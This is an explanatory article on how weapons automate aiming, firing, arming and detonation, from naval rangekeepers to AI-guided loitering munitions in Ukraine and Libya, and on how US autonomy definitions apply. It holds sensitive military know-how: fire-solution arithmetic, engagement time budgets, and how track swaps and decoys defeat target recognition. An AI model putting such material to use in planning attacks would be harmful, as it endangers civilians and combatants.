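# Fire Control Automation in Autonomous Weapons: Who or What Decides Aiming, Firing, Arming and Detonation

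## The four decisions between choosing a target and an explosion

Fire control is the set of sensors, computation and controls that turns a chosen target into a correctly aimed and timed shot. The term comes from naval gunnery. *Introduction to Fire Control*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook from the 1950s, defines it as the technique of "delivering effective fire on a selected target", so fire control begins after somebody has picked the target. Machines have done parts of the work for more than a century.

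Most public argument about autonomous weapons concerns whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom or what to attack. After that choice, a person or machine must still make four decisions: where to aim, when to fire, when to arm the warhead so that it can explode, and when to detonate it. A commander can choose the target personally and still leave all four to equipment. Navies were delegating some of them long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence in weapons.

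### One engagement from detection to detonation

An engagement is one attack on one target or target group, from the decision to attack to its effect. *Chapter 1 Introduction*, from a naval weapons textbook that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online, describes a fictional engagement. A guided missile cruiser is on alert about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast when a receiver detects a radar signal. The equipment compares the signal with a stored library of known emitters. The receiver gives the direction of the source but not its distance. The ship's long-range search radar measures the distance, and a second radar measures the altitude.

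The system then uses repeated measurements to keep a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed, called a track. In this case the object is an attack aircraft of a type that can carry anti-ship missiles. As it nears the range at which it could launch one, its radar switches from searching to following a single target. The officer on watch reads this as hostile intent under the rules of engagement, decides to defend the ship, and selects a surface-to-air missile. A person has now chosen the target, though on evidence that machines collected and sorted.

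Aiming comes next, and a computer program does all the calculations. When the aircraft comes within range, the program uses the aircraft's course and speed to predict a point where the missile can meet it. Gunners and missile crews call this computed aim a fire solution. Aiming continues after launch, as the ship's sensors track both the missile and the aircraft and the ship sends the missile corrections in flight.

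The officer still decides whether to fire. On hearing that the system has locked on, the officer can authorise the launch or refuse. But the computer has narrowed that decision by working out when the aircraft is close enough for a shot to succeed.

The textbook story leaves out arming. A warhead that could detonate on the launcher would endanger the cruiser, so the warhead arms only after launch. Once armed, it will detonate if its fuze gives the signal. The fuze determines when a munition detonates and keeps it from detonating earlier. A safety and arming device inside the fuze blocks detonation until set conditions are met.

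The missile detonates beside the aircraft. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 1*, a related Navy textbook, sorts projectile fuzes by function into impact, time and proximity types. The cruiser's missile carries a proximity fuze, which senses a nearby target and sets off the warhead without a direct hit. A person could not time this detonation, because a missile at twice the speed of sound covers roughly 150 metres in a quarter of a second, about the time a person needs to react to a signal.

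So the officer makes one of the four decisions, and equipment makes the other three. The FAS chapter ends by placing a human being "at the functional center of every weapon system". In the chapter's example, this is true of choosing the target and launching the weapon. It is true of aiming, arming and detonation only in the sense that people built the equipment and chose to use it.

### Three times at which a decision can be settled

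The phrase "the machine decided" doesn't specify when the decision was made. Designers may have made it years earlier, when they wrote a rule into the weapon. Whoever set up the mission may have made it hours earlier, by entering an area, a time limit or a fuze setting. Or a person may have made it during the engagement, or the machine may have calculated it then from sensor measurements.

Two American weapons described in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) show how the three times combine. Robert Work was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. The Navy fielded the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine containing a torpedo, in 1979. Its designers made its sonar logic ignore surface ships and listen for submarines. Naval planners chose where to lay the mine and when to activate it. Once active, the mine was to release its torpedo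 when it detected a hostile submarine, so no person chose the exact time of release.

The other weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition that the US military developed to hunt mobile missile launchers after the 1991 Gulf War. Designers coded its library of approved targets, planners would have set a search area of up to 62 square miles (more for closer targets, because it would have had fuel to spare), and the munition would have found the launcher. It passed its tests, but defence leaders declined to field it. They thought the risk of an unintended engagement, an attack on something nobody meant to attack, was too high and grew with the search area and the length of the mission. The planner's choice of search area would therefore have affected the risk, even though the software stayed the same.

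When something goes wrong and people say "the machine decided", whom to question depends on how the decision was made. If the weapon carried out a rule written during its design, the questions are for the designers and those who tested their work. If it carried out a setting, they are for the planner. If it computed an answer that nobody knew beforehand, the people who released it should be asked whether they understood the range of answers it might produce. Most real cases mix these. For example, the designers of a proximity fuze decide what counts as near enough, and the fuze detects during the engagement when that condition is met.

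The table below sorts the four decisions this way for four weapons. The missile is the cruiser's. The close-in gun is a radar-directed, rapid-firing gun that many warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. The table describes it in automatic mode. A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Models differ, so the entries describe the usual arrangement.

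| Weapon | Aim | Fire | Arm | Detonate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shooter, during the engagement | Shooter, during the engagement | No such step: an ordinary bullet holds no explosive charge | No such step |
| Ship-launched guided missile | Computer and guidance system, during the engagement | Officer, during the engagement | Designers fix the conditions; the missile senses them after launch | Designers fix the rule; the fuze senses the target |
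| Close-in defence gun, automatic mode | Computer, during the engagement | Crew enable the mode at set-up; the computer picks the moment; the crew can stop it | No such step for solid shot; for explosive shells, designers fix the conditions | No such step for solid shot; for explosive shells, the fuze acts on a rule or setting |
| Loitering munition | Planners set the search area; a remote pilot or onboard software steers the dive | Crew launch it; an operator or the software starts the dive | Designers fix the conditions, which may include an operator's command | Designers fix the rule; the fuze senses impact or nearness |

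Firing a loitering munition involves two acts, the launch and the start of the dive. The launch commits the crew to very little, since the drone may circle and find nothing. The start of the dive corresponds to pulling a trigger. Someone who says "a human fired it" may mean either act. With the close-in gun, the crew effectively decides to fire when they switch on the automatic mode, perhaps long before any missile appears.

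The two right-hand columns look much the same for every weapon that carries an explosive. Designers set the conditions for arming and detonation in advance, and a device applies them.

### How machines took over the chain

Before 1800, a naval gunner decided where to aim and when to fire, the only two of the four decisions that existed then. *Introduction to Fire Control* gives the battle ranges of the period as about 50 yards or less, and gunners aimed by eye. To allow for the ship's roll, some hung a cannonball from a spar as a pendulum and lit the charge just before it swung parallel to the mast.

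Longer ranges broke the arrangement. A shell that spends half a minute in the air has to go to where the target will be, and early in the twentieth century naval officers began plotting ranges against time on paper to find how quickly the distance was changing. The mechanical rangekeeper did the same with gears and a clock. Its principle fits on one line:

predicted range = present range + (rate of change of range × time)

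A ship 15,000 yards away and closing at 10 yards a second will be 14,700 yards away after a shell's 30-second flight, if it holds its course. The US Navy's simplest rangekeeper, the "Baby Ford", computed how fast the range and bearing were changing and kept the present range up to date. Later machines also accounted for wind, the behaviour of the gun, and the pitch and roll of the deck.

Control of firing also moved, from many people to one. Gun crews had fired at will, which made it almost impossible to tell whose shells were landing where. Navies therefore put a control officer at a high station with a sighting instrument, the director, and wired a master key into the firing circuits of all the guns. Closing the key fired every gun that was ready. In the fully developed system, computers kept the guns continuously aimed, and a person fired them by closing the key.

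Aircraft made detonation part of the fire control calculation. A shell is unlikely to hit a fast aeroplane directly, so it has to burst close by. *Antiaircraft Problem (Analytical)*, in the same Navy textbook, sets out a mid-century method for calculating the fuze setting along with the aim. The proximity fuze of the Second World War moved that decision from the ship to the shell, where a miniature radio transmitter detected the target. *Detection, Observation, and Fire Control Systems*, an encyclopedia article, treats this fuze as fire control in a single dimension, which guided missiles extended to the other dimensions. The fuze determined where along its path the shell burst, but could not change the path.

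Self-steering munitions also arrived during World War II. Work counts the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in its attack sequence. It entered combat in May 1943, using underwater microphones around its middle to home in on the sound of German submarines.

Digital computers then automated surveillance. From the late 1950s the SAGE air defence system combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, generated tracks automatically, and showed operators which defences were within range of an intruder, but the operators gave the order. The Navy began a smaller shipboard counterpart, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. By the 1980s the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence systems had automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle one target at a time. In those modes, a computer could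 select a target and fire while operators watched.

The newest step is image recognition. Older target-recognition software compared a sensor's readings with a library of approved signatures, while newer software learns what a tank or an aircraft looks like from many example images. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), each drone could also adjust its flight path after losing its radio link, identify and prioritise targets by onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. In these accounts, the new capabilities are finding the target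 and steering to it, since weapons have long been able to detonate on impact.

It is unclear how far this automation has gone. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, as autonomous, and adds that the weapon can reportedly run the whole sequence without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", but one sentence earlier it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less than end-to-end autonomy. The Ukrainian description also comes from the country under attack. It is safer to treat the V2U as a weapon that may select its own targets than as a proven case of full autonomy.

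### What the US definitions cover

Much of this debate uses vocabulary from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the directive for an update, but no new text had appeared by early December 2026.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person activates it, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to Work, the difference is one of order, because a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects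 the target after a person activates it.

Many writers describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", operator-supervised ones with a human "on the loop", and full autonomy with a human "out of the loop". As these phrases are usually used, a weapon with a human in the loop waits for a person to act before it proceeds, one with a human on the loop proceeds unless someone stops it, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input after activation.

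The match is only rough. A fire-and-forget missile, which homes on its target with no further help from whoever launched it, is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the target. After launch, though, that person may have no way to steer it, stop it from arming or prevent it from exploding. The human is in the loop for selection and firing but out of it for everything later, so the phrase makes sense only when the writer specifies which decision it refers to.

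The American directive classifies weapons by whether a human operator or the weapon selects the target. It defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The directive's glossary does not define "engage". A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets automatically, rank the ones an operator has selected, determine the "timing of when to fire" and guide itself to the target in the final phase, so long as the operator keeps control over selection. A weapon can therefore automate both aiming and firing and still count as semi-autonomous.

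These definitions do not mention arming or detonation. The omission is reasonable because both have traditionally belonged to weapon safety, which the directive covers elsewhere by requiring designers to follow the military's general system safety standard. As a result, though, a weapon can automate all four decisions and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator picked the target.

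Under these definitions, the cruiser's missile in the table is semi-autonomous. The close-in gun in automatic mode is operator-supervised, and it is exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need because it defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack. The rifle is not covered, because the directive does not apply to unguided munitions. The loitering munition could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, and sometimes the same model could be either. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can run an entire mission alone and which the company has marketed with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. By that account, the drones could operate autonomously, but their design and operating procedures make them semi-autonomous.

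Outsiders have trouble applying such a test. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. The missing data link does not prove full autonomy, because a person may have selected the target before the link went down.

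A person's selection of a target can also go out of date before the weapon arrives. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker, the missile's own sensor, switches on. The person selects the targets by choosing where and when to launch, so the selection is good only while the targets stay put. A hypothetical in Just Security has a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

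Work reads the policy as allowing a weapon to destroy any member of a group and remain semi-autonomous, once a person has approved an attack on that group. His example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small submunitions, each able to find its own armoured vehicle. The argument is persuasive when submunitions strike within seconds of release. It is much weaker after 20 minutes, when the group a person approved may no longer exist as a group. The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further input. But this is a performance requirement, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains no time limit.

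In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says "He is simply wrong." The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Work, who defends that wording, notes that it does not require a human either in the loop or on the loop. He points out that supervising every step of a CBU-105 attack would take 40 operators, one for each submunition.

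*Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that assigns targets to whole groups of drones. The definition would still be based on selecting and engaging targets, and the change would add nothing about arming or detonation.

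## Aiming: predicting where the target will be and steering to it

Aiming at a moving target means predicting where it will be, steering the munition after it, or both. Machines do this far better than people, but they do it equally well when the target is the wrong one.

### What goes into a fire solution

A fire solution draws on the target's track, the munition's time of flight, the launcher's own motion, and ballistics, meaning everything that bends or slows the munition in flight. The antiaircraft chapter of *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 2* lists the ballistic corrections as gravity, the sideways drift of a spinning shell, wind, muzzle velocity and air density. A ship also rolls and pitches, so a gyroscope supplies a steady horizontal reference for measuring the deck's tilt.

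What comes out is brief by comparison. A gun mount can only turn and tilt, so the whole calculation ends in two angles.

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 2* separates two delays that make prediction necessary. Some time passes between measuring the target's position and pointing the gun, and more passes while the shell is in the air. Take the second delay alone. An aircraft crosses in front of a gun at 200 metres a second, and the shell needs two seconds to reach it:

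lead = target speed × time of flight = 200 m/s × 2 s = 400 m

The gun has to point 400 metres ahead of the aircraft. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* compares this to a hunter aiming ahead of a flying duck, and adds that the hunter must also aim above the duck if it is climbing.

Like the rangekeeper's sum, this one assumes that the target will carry on as before. Suppose that the pilot turns just as the shell leaves the barrel, accelerating sideways at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity:

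distance from the predicted point = ½ × acceleration × time² = ½ × 20 m/s² × (2 s)² = 40 m

The computer's solution was correct for the aircraft's original course, but the aircraft turned after the gun fired, so a faster computer would not have helped. The error from the turn grows with the square of the flight time, so the prediction would be off by 10 metres for a one-second flight and 160 metres for a four-second flight. Measurement errors grow more slowly. If the track has the speed wrong by 5 m/s, the aim is off by 10 metres after two seconds and 20 after four.

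Gunners could reduce the error by shortening the shells' flight, as the US Navy's last-ditch Phalanx gun does by firing at close range, or by watching where the shells fell and correcting the next ones. A guided munition can keep correcting its course after launch. If it makes its last correction half a second before impact, the same turn moves the aircraft only 2.5 metres from its predicted position. This assumes that the munition can turn sharply enough to follow, but it explains why designers put so much effort into the last moments of flight.

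### What the aim leaves out

The lead calculation is the same for an airliner and a bomber, so either one crossing at 200 metres a second needs a lead of 400 metres. Any label attached to the track ("hostile", "missile") comes from another source, such as a radio reply, a library of radar signals or an officer's judgement. When the label is wrong, accurate aiming makes the result worse, as it did in 2003 when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

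The lawfulness of an attack also depends on facts that the track does not contain, such as what the object is used for, who is near it, and whether the people in it are trying to surrender. A weapon is called precise if it hits close to the tracked object.

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* report, however, mentions experts who think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. Precision spares people who are 40 metres from a legitimate target, but it doesn't protect people who are targeted by mistake unless the weapon can also recognise the mistake and break off the attack, which is much harder than steering.

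### After the data link is lost

Terminal guidance, in which a munition steers itself over the last part of its flight, has spread quickly in Ukraine because both armies jam radio links. A remotely piloted drone is most likely to lose its link to the pilot when it is flying low and close to the enemy. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) counts terminal guidance among the narrow, predictable tasks that developers can train software to do with little computing power.

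Software can steer a drone to a target without identifying it, as in the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator selects a target in the video and locks on to it. Onboard software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the flight path, but does not recognise the object as a tank or a truck. The attack continues even if the link fails. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, and says that all the mass-produced variants have some basic AI functions.

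The operator chooses the target and when to lock on. The munition then determines which part of each new image is still that target, many times a second. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. If a bus then pulls up beside the target, a drone that is tracking a patch of contrast will continue its attack.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition made by AeroVironment, belongs in the same group. Just Security writes that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but that operators flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. The Russian Lancet may work in much the same way, though its maker suggests it is more autonomous. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the last phase. Reports from the maker also say the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian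 specialists who studied footage of those strikes told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

Following one object is not sharply distinct from choosing another. Suppose a locked-on truck drives behind a barn. A munition that flies on towards where the truck should reappear is still following it. If the munition instead searches the area for something that looks like the truck, it may settle on a different truck. If its instructions allow any truck on that road, it is selecting targets in the full sense of the American directive. All three cases can use the same operation, comparing the camera's picture with a stored description, but they differ in how loose the description is and how much ground the search covers.

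In a 2021 statement reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings match a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. The user chooses neither the specific target nor the exact time and place of the strike. With a locked-on drone, the user has chosen at least the specific target, if the lock holds.

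### Five weapons and the evidence about them

The table below compares five weapons often cited in arguments about autonomy. The last column matters most because the evidence ranges from uncontested description to flat contradiction.

| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What the weapon does without a link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The search area; the kind of radar signal that counts as a target | Finds an emitting radar and dives on it | Uncontested; the maker itself calls it autonomous |
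| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | The individual target | Pursues that target through the final dive | Published description of a capability |
| Operation Spiderweb drones | The airfields, the routes and the aircraft to hit | Keeps to its route; may also refine the aim | Damage documented; accounts of the last seconds conflict |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Unknown | A UN panel's assertion, which the maker denies |
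| V2U | The mission, stored pictures of the terrain, the types of target | Navigates; reportedly selects targets | Wreckage for the missing radio; mostly Ukrainian intelligence for the rest |

The Harpy, an Israeli design from the 1980s, is the oldest of these weapons. According to James Vincent's article in Rešlová's collection, a crew fires it into an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, listening for air defence radars. It waits because air defence units often switch their radars off to avoid attack. Nobody picks the individual radar, so the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon by the American definition. It has caused little public alarm in decades of service because its target profile is narrow; the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out in the article that a child in the street isn't carrying a high-powered radar.

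The results of Spiderweb, the 2025 raid on Russian bombers, are better established than the method. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) finds that the attackers targeted five airbases and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four; the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that ordinary hobbyists' autopilot software kept the drones on course when the signal dropped, and that AI may have directed them to weak points on the aircraft. Scripps News instead reports that pilots regained control near the target and steered by hand into the bombers' fuel tanks. Ukraine's security service, as quoted by National Security Journal, spoke of combining "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention", which fits either account, and both may be true of different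 drones. In every account, people had chosen the airfields and the kind of aircraft long before the raid.

The Kargu-2 dispute rests on two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). In the first, the panel attributes the attacks to armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", without specifying which. In the second, it says that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". That does not establish that the data link was off during any attack or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, and the passage gives no date or place for such a death. In the panel's list of arms transfers, the Kargu-2 first appears on 27 May 2020, two months after the start of the offensive in question.

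Press reports made the sourcing sound more definite than it was. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* says that a footnote traces the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. In the panel's text, that footnote is attached to a later sentence about the jamming of the other side's drones. The sentences about the Kargu-2 cite only an annex on the weapon.

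STM, the manufacturer, is also an unreliable source, because it has reason to advertise autonomy when selling the drone and to deny it when accused of making a killer robot. Its website described an autonomous mode in which the drone uses AI to identify targets, and its publicity listed "vehicle, person etc." among those targets. After the UN report, its chief executive told journalists that an operator has to press a button, as EurAsian Times reports. A Turkish official, in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, also said that the armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, doubted that the drone was much more sophisticated than earlier loitering munitions. Outside observers may never settle the matter because, as Kallenborn points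 out, a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, but that an operator can also fly it over the Ukrainian mobile phone network. This description comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which is also the source of the claim that the drone is autonomous. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for connecting to a mobile network, while those recovered in October and November had none.

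This sequence weakens one of the best-known stories about the drone. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous selection by a group, but the drones recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven. CSIS also suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on one another's wings, but says this is an inference. The later wreckage, which had no radio, is better evidence of autonomy because an operator could not have redirected those drones in flight. It still doesn't show whether the drone searches for targets or flies to a place that somebody entered.

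A strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 comes closer to answering that. A Molniya heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it selected its exact target itself, probably propane tanks. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet that summarised the report, lists the evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas, the group of about six transmitted no radio signals, and the small Nvidia computer on board was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

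All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and the computers that the *Times* photographed came from two other drones. Still, missing antennas and readable code are far stronger evidence than anything published about Libya. The case is hard to classify under the American definitions. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the drone only refined the aim, but if the target was a tank within the station, the drone selected it. In either case, people sent the weapon to a civilian petrol station, and a more accurate weapon would have hit it.

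The most extreme case is a Ukrainian test in which people reportedly chose only the area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told *New Scientist* that in 2024 his drones flew to the front with no communications link, set to attack everything they found there. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* relays his statement that the drones killed soldiers and that the company has not repeated the trial. The company had no video feed, so it could not have watched the attack.

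### What a hit rate measures

Figures for how often such weapons hit are scarce and come from vendors. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its Hivemind software strike their targets at a rate of 75 per cent or higher in real conflicts. That may be accurate, but to use the figure, a buyer would need to know which munitions it covers. The rate would be much higher if it counted only munitions that reached the target area and locked on than if it counted all those launched, including any that crashed or that the enemy shot down.

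A buyer would also need to know who decided what counted as a hit. The hit rate measures steering if a person chose each target, but if the software chose, a strike on a truck that the software misidentified as military could be recorded as a success. The hit rate also doesn't show whether the remaining quarter or less of the munitions fell in a field or on a house, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding where to use the weapon.

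### How the aim ends up on the wrong object

A common error is to attach a track to the wrong target, which can happen even when every target has been identified correctly. The sensor delivers separate detections, and the computer matches them to tracks largely by predicting where each target will be, using the same assumption that made the shell miss by 40 metres. Suppose two cars pass behind some trees for two seconds, and either might brake or speed up at 3 m/s². Each could reappear up to 6 metres ahead of or behind its predicted position. If the cars reappear less than 6 metres apart, the computer may attach each track to the other car.

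Engineers call this a track swap. It is dangerous because everything afterwards works properly. The operator approved an attack on a particular car, but the system stored the approval for a track, and that track now follows a different car. The munition accurately hits the second car. Unless a person looks at the picture again before the strike, the system gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

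Decoys work by matching the description that a weapon's software uses to identify targets. A transmitter that imitates an air defence radar fits the Harpy's description of a target, and an inflatable tank may fit an image recogniser's. The software has made no error in such cases, since the object did match. Most decoys only waste a munition, but an attack on a decoy in a village can kill or injure the people who live there.

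Civilian vehicles that look like military ones are a harder problem than deliberate decoys. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else on a battlefield resembles them. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles, which a drone could distinguish from civilian traffic only by seeing uniformed soldiers climb in. The problem gets worse as the number of civilians rises. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 95 per cent of military vans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. In an area with 10 military vans and 200 civilian ones, it would flag about 9 or 10 military vans and 10 civilian ones. Slightly more than half of its targets would be civilian, even though it classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. This problem does not arise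 when a person has picked out one van and the munition only has to follow it.

The V2U may have an even cruder filter. CSIS says that it picks out vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that V2Us have attacked groups of people at markets. The entry does not establish whether software or an operator chose those targets, but a filter of this kind would not protect people at a busy market, where there is plenty of contrast, shape and motion.

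Image recognition also fails in ways that are hard to predict. Kallenborn cites a study in which changing a single pixel altered how a system classified a picture, and he says nobody knows how often such errors happen in real use. What the software can recognize depends on its training images. Ukraine's military intelligence reportedly trained the Spiderweb software on hundreds of images of Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava. The real targets were the same types of aircraft, parked in the open, so the attack matched the training conditions about as closely as combat allows. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was trained in virtual reality to recognize its targets, according to Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed. Smoke, snow, an unusual angle or a half-collapsed roof can make a scene look unlike anything in the training set, and the software may still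 report a match with high confidence. Testers can try only a sample of such conditions before the weapon is used.

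## Firing: who or what chooses the moment

A person may decide to fire and leave only the exact instant to a machine, or may leave the whole decision to the machine. Weapons in service use three arrangements. Under timed consent, a person agrees to a particular shot and a computer picks the instant. Under fire-unless-vetoed, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. Under standing permission, a person switches the system on and it fires whenever its conditions are met, and nobody can stop an individual shot in time.

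The three correspond roughly to a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) applies these categories to autonomous machines in general, including thermostats and cars.

### A person consents and the computer picks the instant

A gun on a rolling ship points at its target only for a moment in each roll. Gunners once judged that moment with a hanging cannonball. Around the end of the First World War, the Royal Navy automated this judgment with the Henderson firing gear. The gunlayer held the trigger closed, and a gyroscope completed the firing circuit when the roll brought the sight onto the target. A person decided that the guns should fire at that ship within the next few seconds, and the gyroscope set the exact moment.

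A tank gunner picks a target, measures its range with a laser and presses the trigger, while a computer sets the gun's elevation and lead. On rough ground the heavy gun lags slightly behind the sight, so many tanks delay the shot until the two line up. The delay is usually too short for the gunner to notice.

Smart rifle sights automate the timing of a soldier's shot. With the SMASH sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, the shooter locks on to a target in the display and holds the trigger down. The sight tracks the target, works out how far ahead of it to aim, and lets the rifle fire only when it calculates that the shot will hit. Several armies have bought the sight, largely to shoot at small drones, which are hard to hit with an ordinary rifle.

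In all these cases, the person authorises one shot or burst at one target, and only for as long as they keep pressing. This is the narrowest of the three permissions and the easiest to withdraw. This arrangement also reduces stray bullets, because the sight holds back shots that would miss.

The weak point is the delay between the trigger squeeze and the shot. Suppose a soldier holds the trigger on a drone flying low along a street, and the sight takes two seconds to find a good aim. If somebody steps onto a balcony behind the drone in the second before the shot, the soldier has to notice and release the trigger, because the sight's calculation covers only the drone. A track swap would do similar harm by applying the soldier's consent to a different object.

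### Permission to fire at targets nobody has seen yet

Under the other two arrangements, the important human act is enabling a mode, which authorises every engagement that fits the system's criteria, including attacks on objects nobody has detected yet. The authorisation lasts until somebody switches the mode off. If a crew enables automatic fire during a missile alarm and forgets about it, the system is still authorised to fire an hour later, when a friendly helicopter may be coming in to land.

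How much a crew authorises when it enables automatic fire depends on the computer's criteria for identifying threats, which are simple. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that air defence systems generally identify threats by trajectory and speed. The computer in the US Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, checks whether an object is getting closer or moving away. A crew that enables automatic fire therefore authorises fire at anything that moves like an enemy missile, though it may think it has authorised fire only at enemy missiles.

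SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries and traces the first, the American Mark 56, to the Second World War. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counts at least 30 countries, but it includes only defences with human-supervised autonomous modes that protect bases and vehicles against attacks with little warning.

A veto adds a second human act, which cancels one engagement and leaves the automatic mode on. Without a usable veto, the weapon fires under standing permission alone. The CAPTOR mine worked this way, since nobody was watching when it released its torpedo. With a ship's gun, it is harder to tell whether the crew has a usable veto, because they sit at the console with the switch in the same position either way. Whether they can veto a shot depends on how much time they have to react to the target.

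### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship detects the missile 15 km away and has a gun with an effective range of 1.5 km.

time to impact = 15,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 50 s

time within gun range = 1,500 m ÷ 300 m/s = 5 s

These round numbers are close to real ones. The Naval History and Heritage Command's official ship history, *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, gives the speed of an Iraqi Silkworm missile in 1991 as 605 knots, or about 311 metres a second. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* lists the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 metres.

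The crew therefore has 45 seconds before the gun can do anything useful. Suppose that the radar needs 5 seconds to build a steady track, that the crew needs 15 to check what the object is, and that the officer needs 10 to hear the report, decide and give the order. That makes 30 seconds and leaves 15 to spare, so timed consent works. (Bullets take a second or two to cover the distance, so a real gun would open fire slightly earlier.)

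If the ship detects the missile later, the crew has no spare time, because it still needs the 25 seconds shown in the table to check and decide. A missile that skims the sea stays below the radar's horizon for most of its flight, so late detection is normal.

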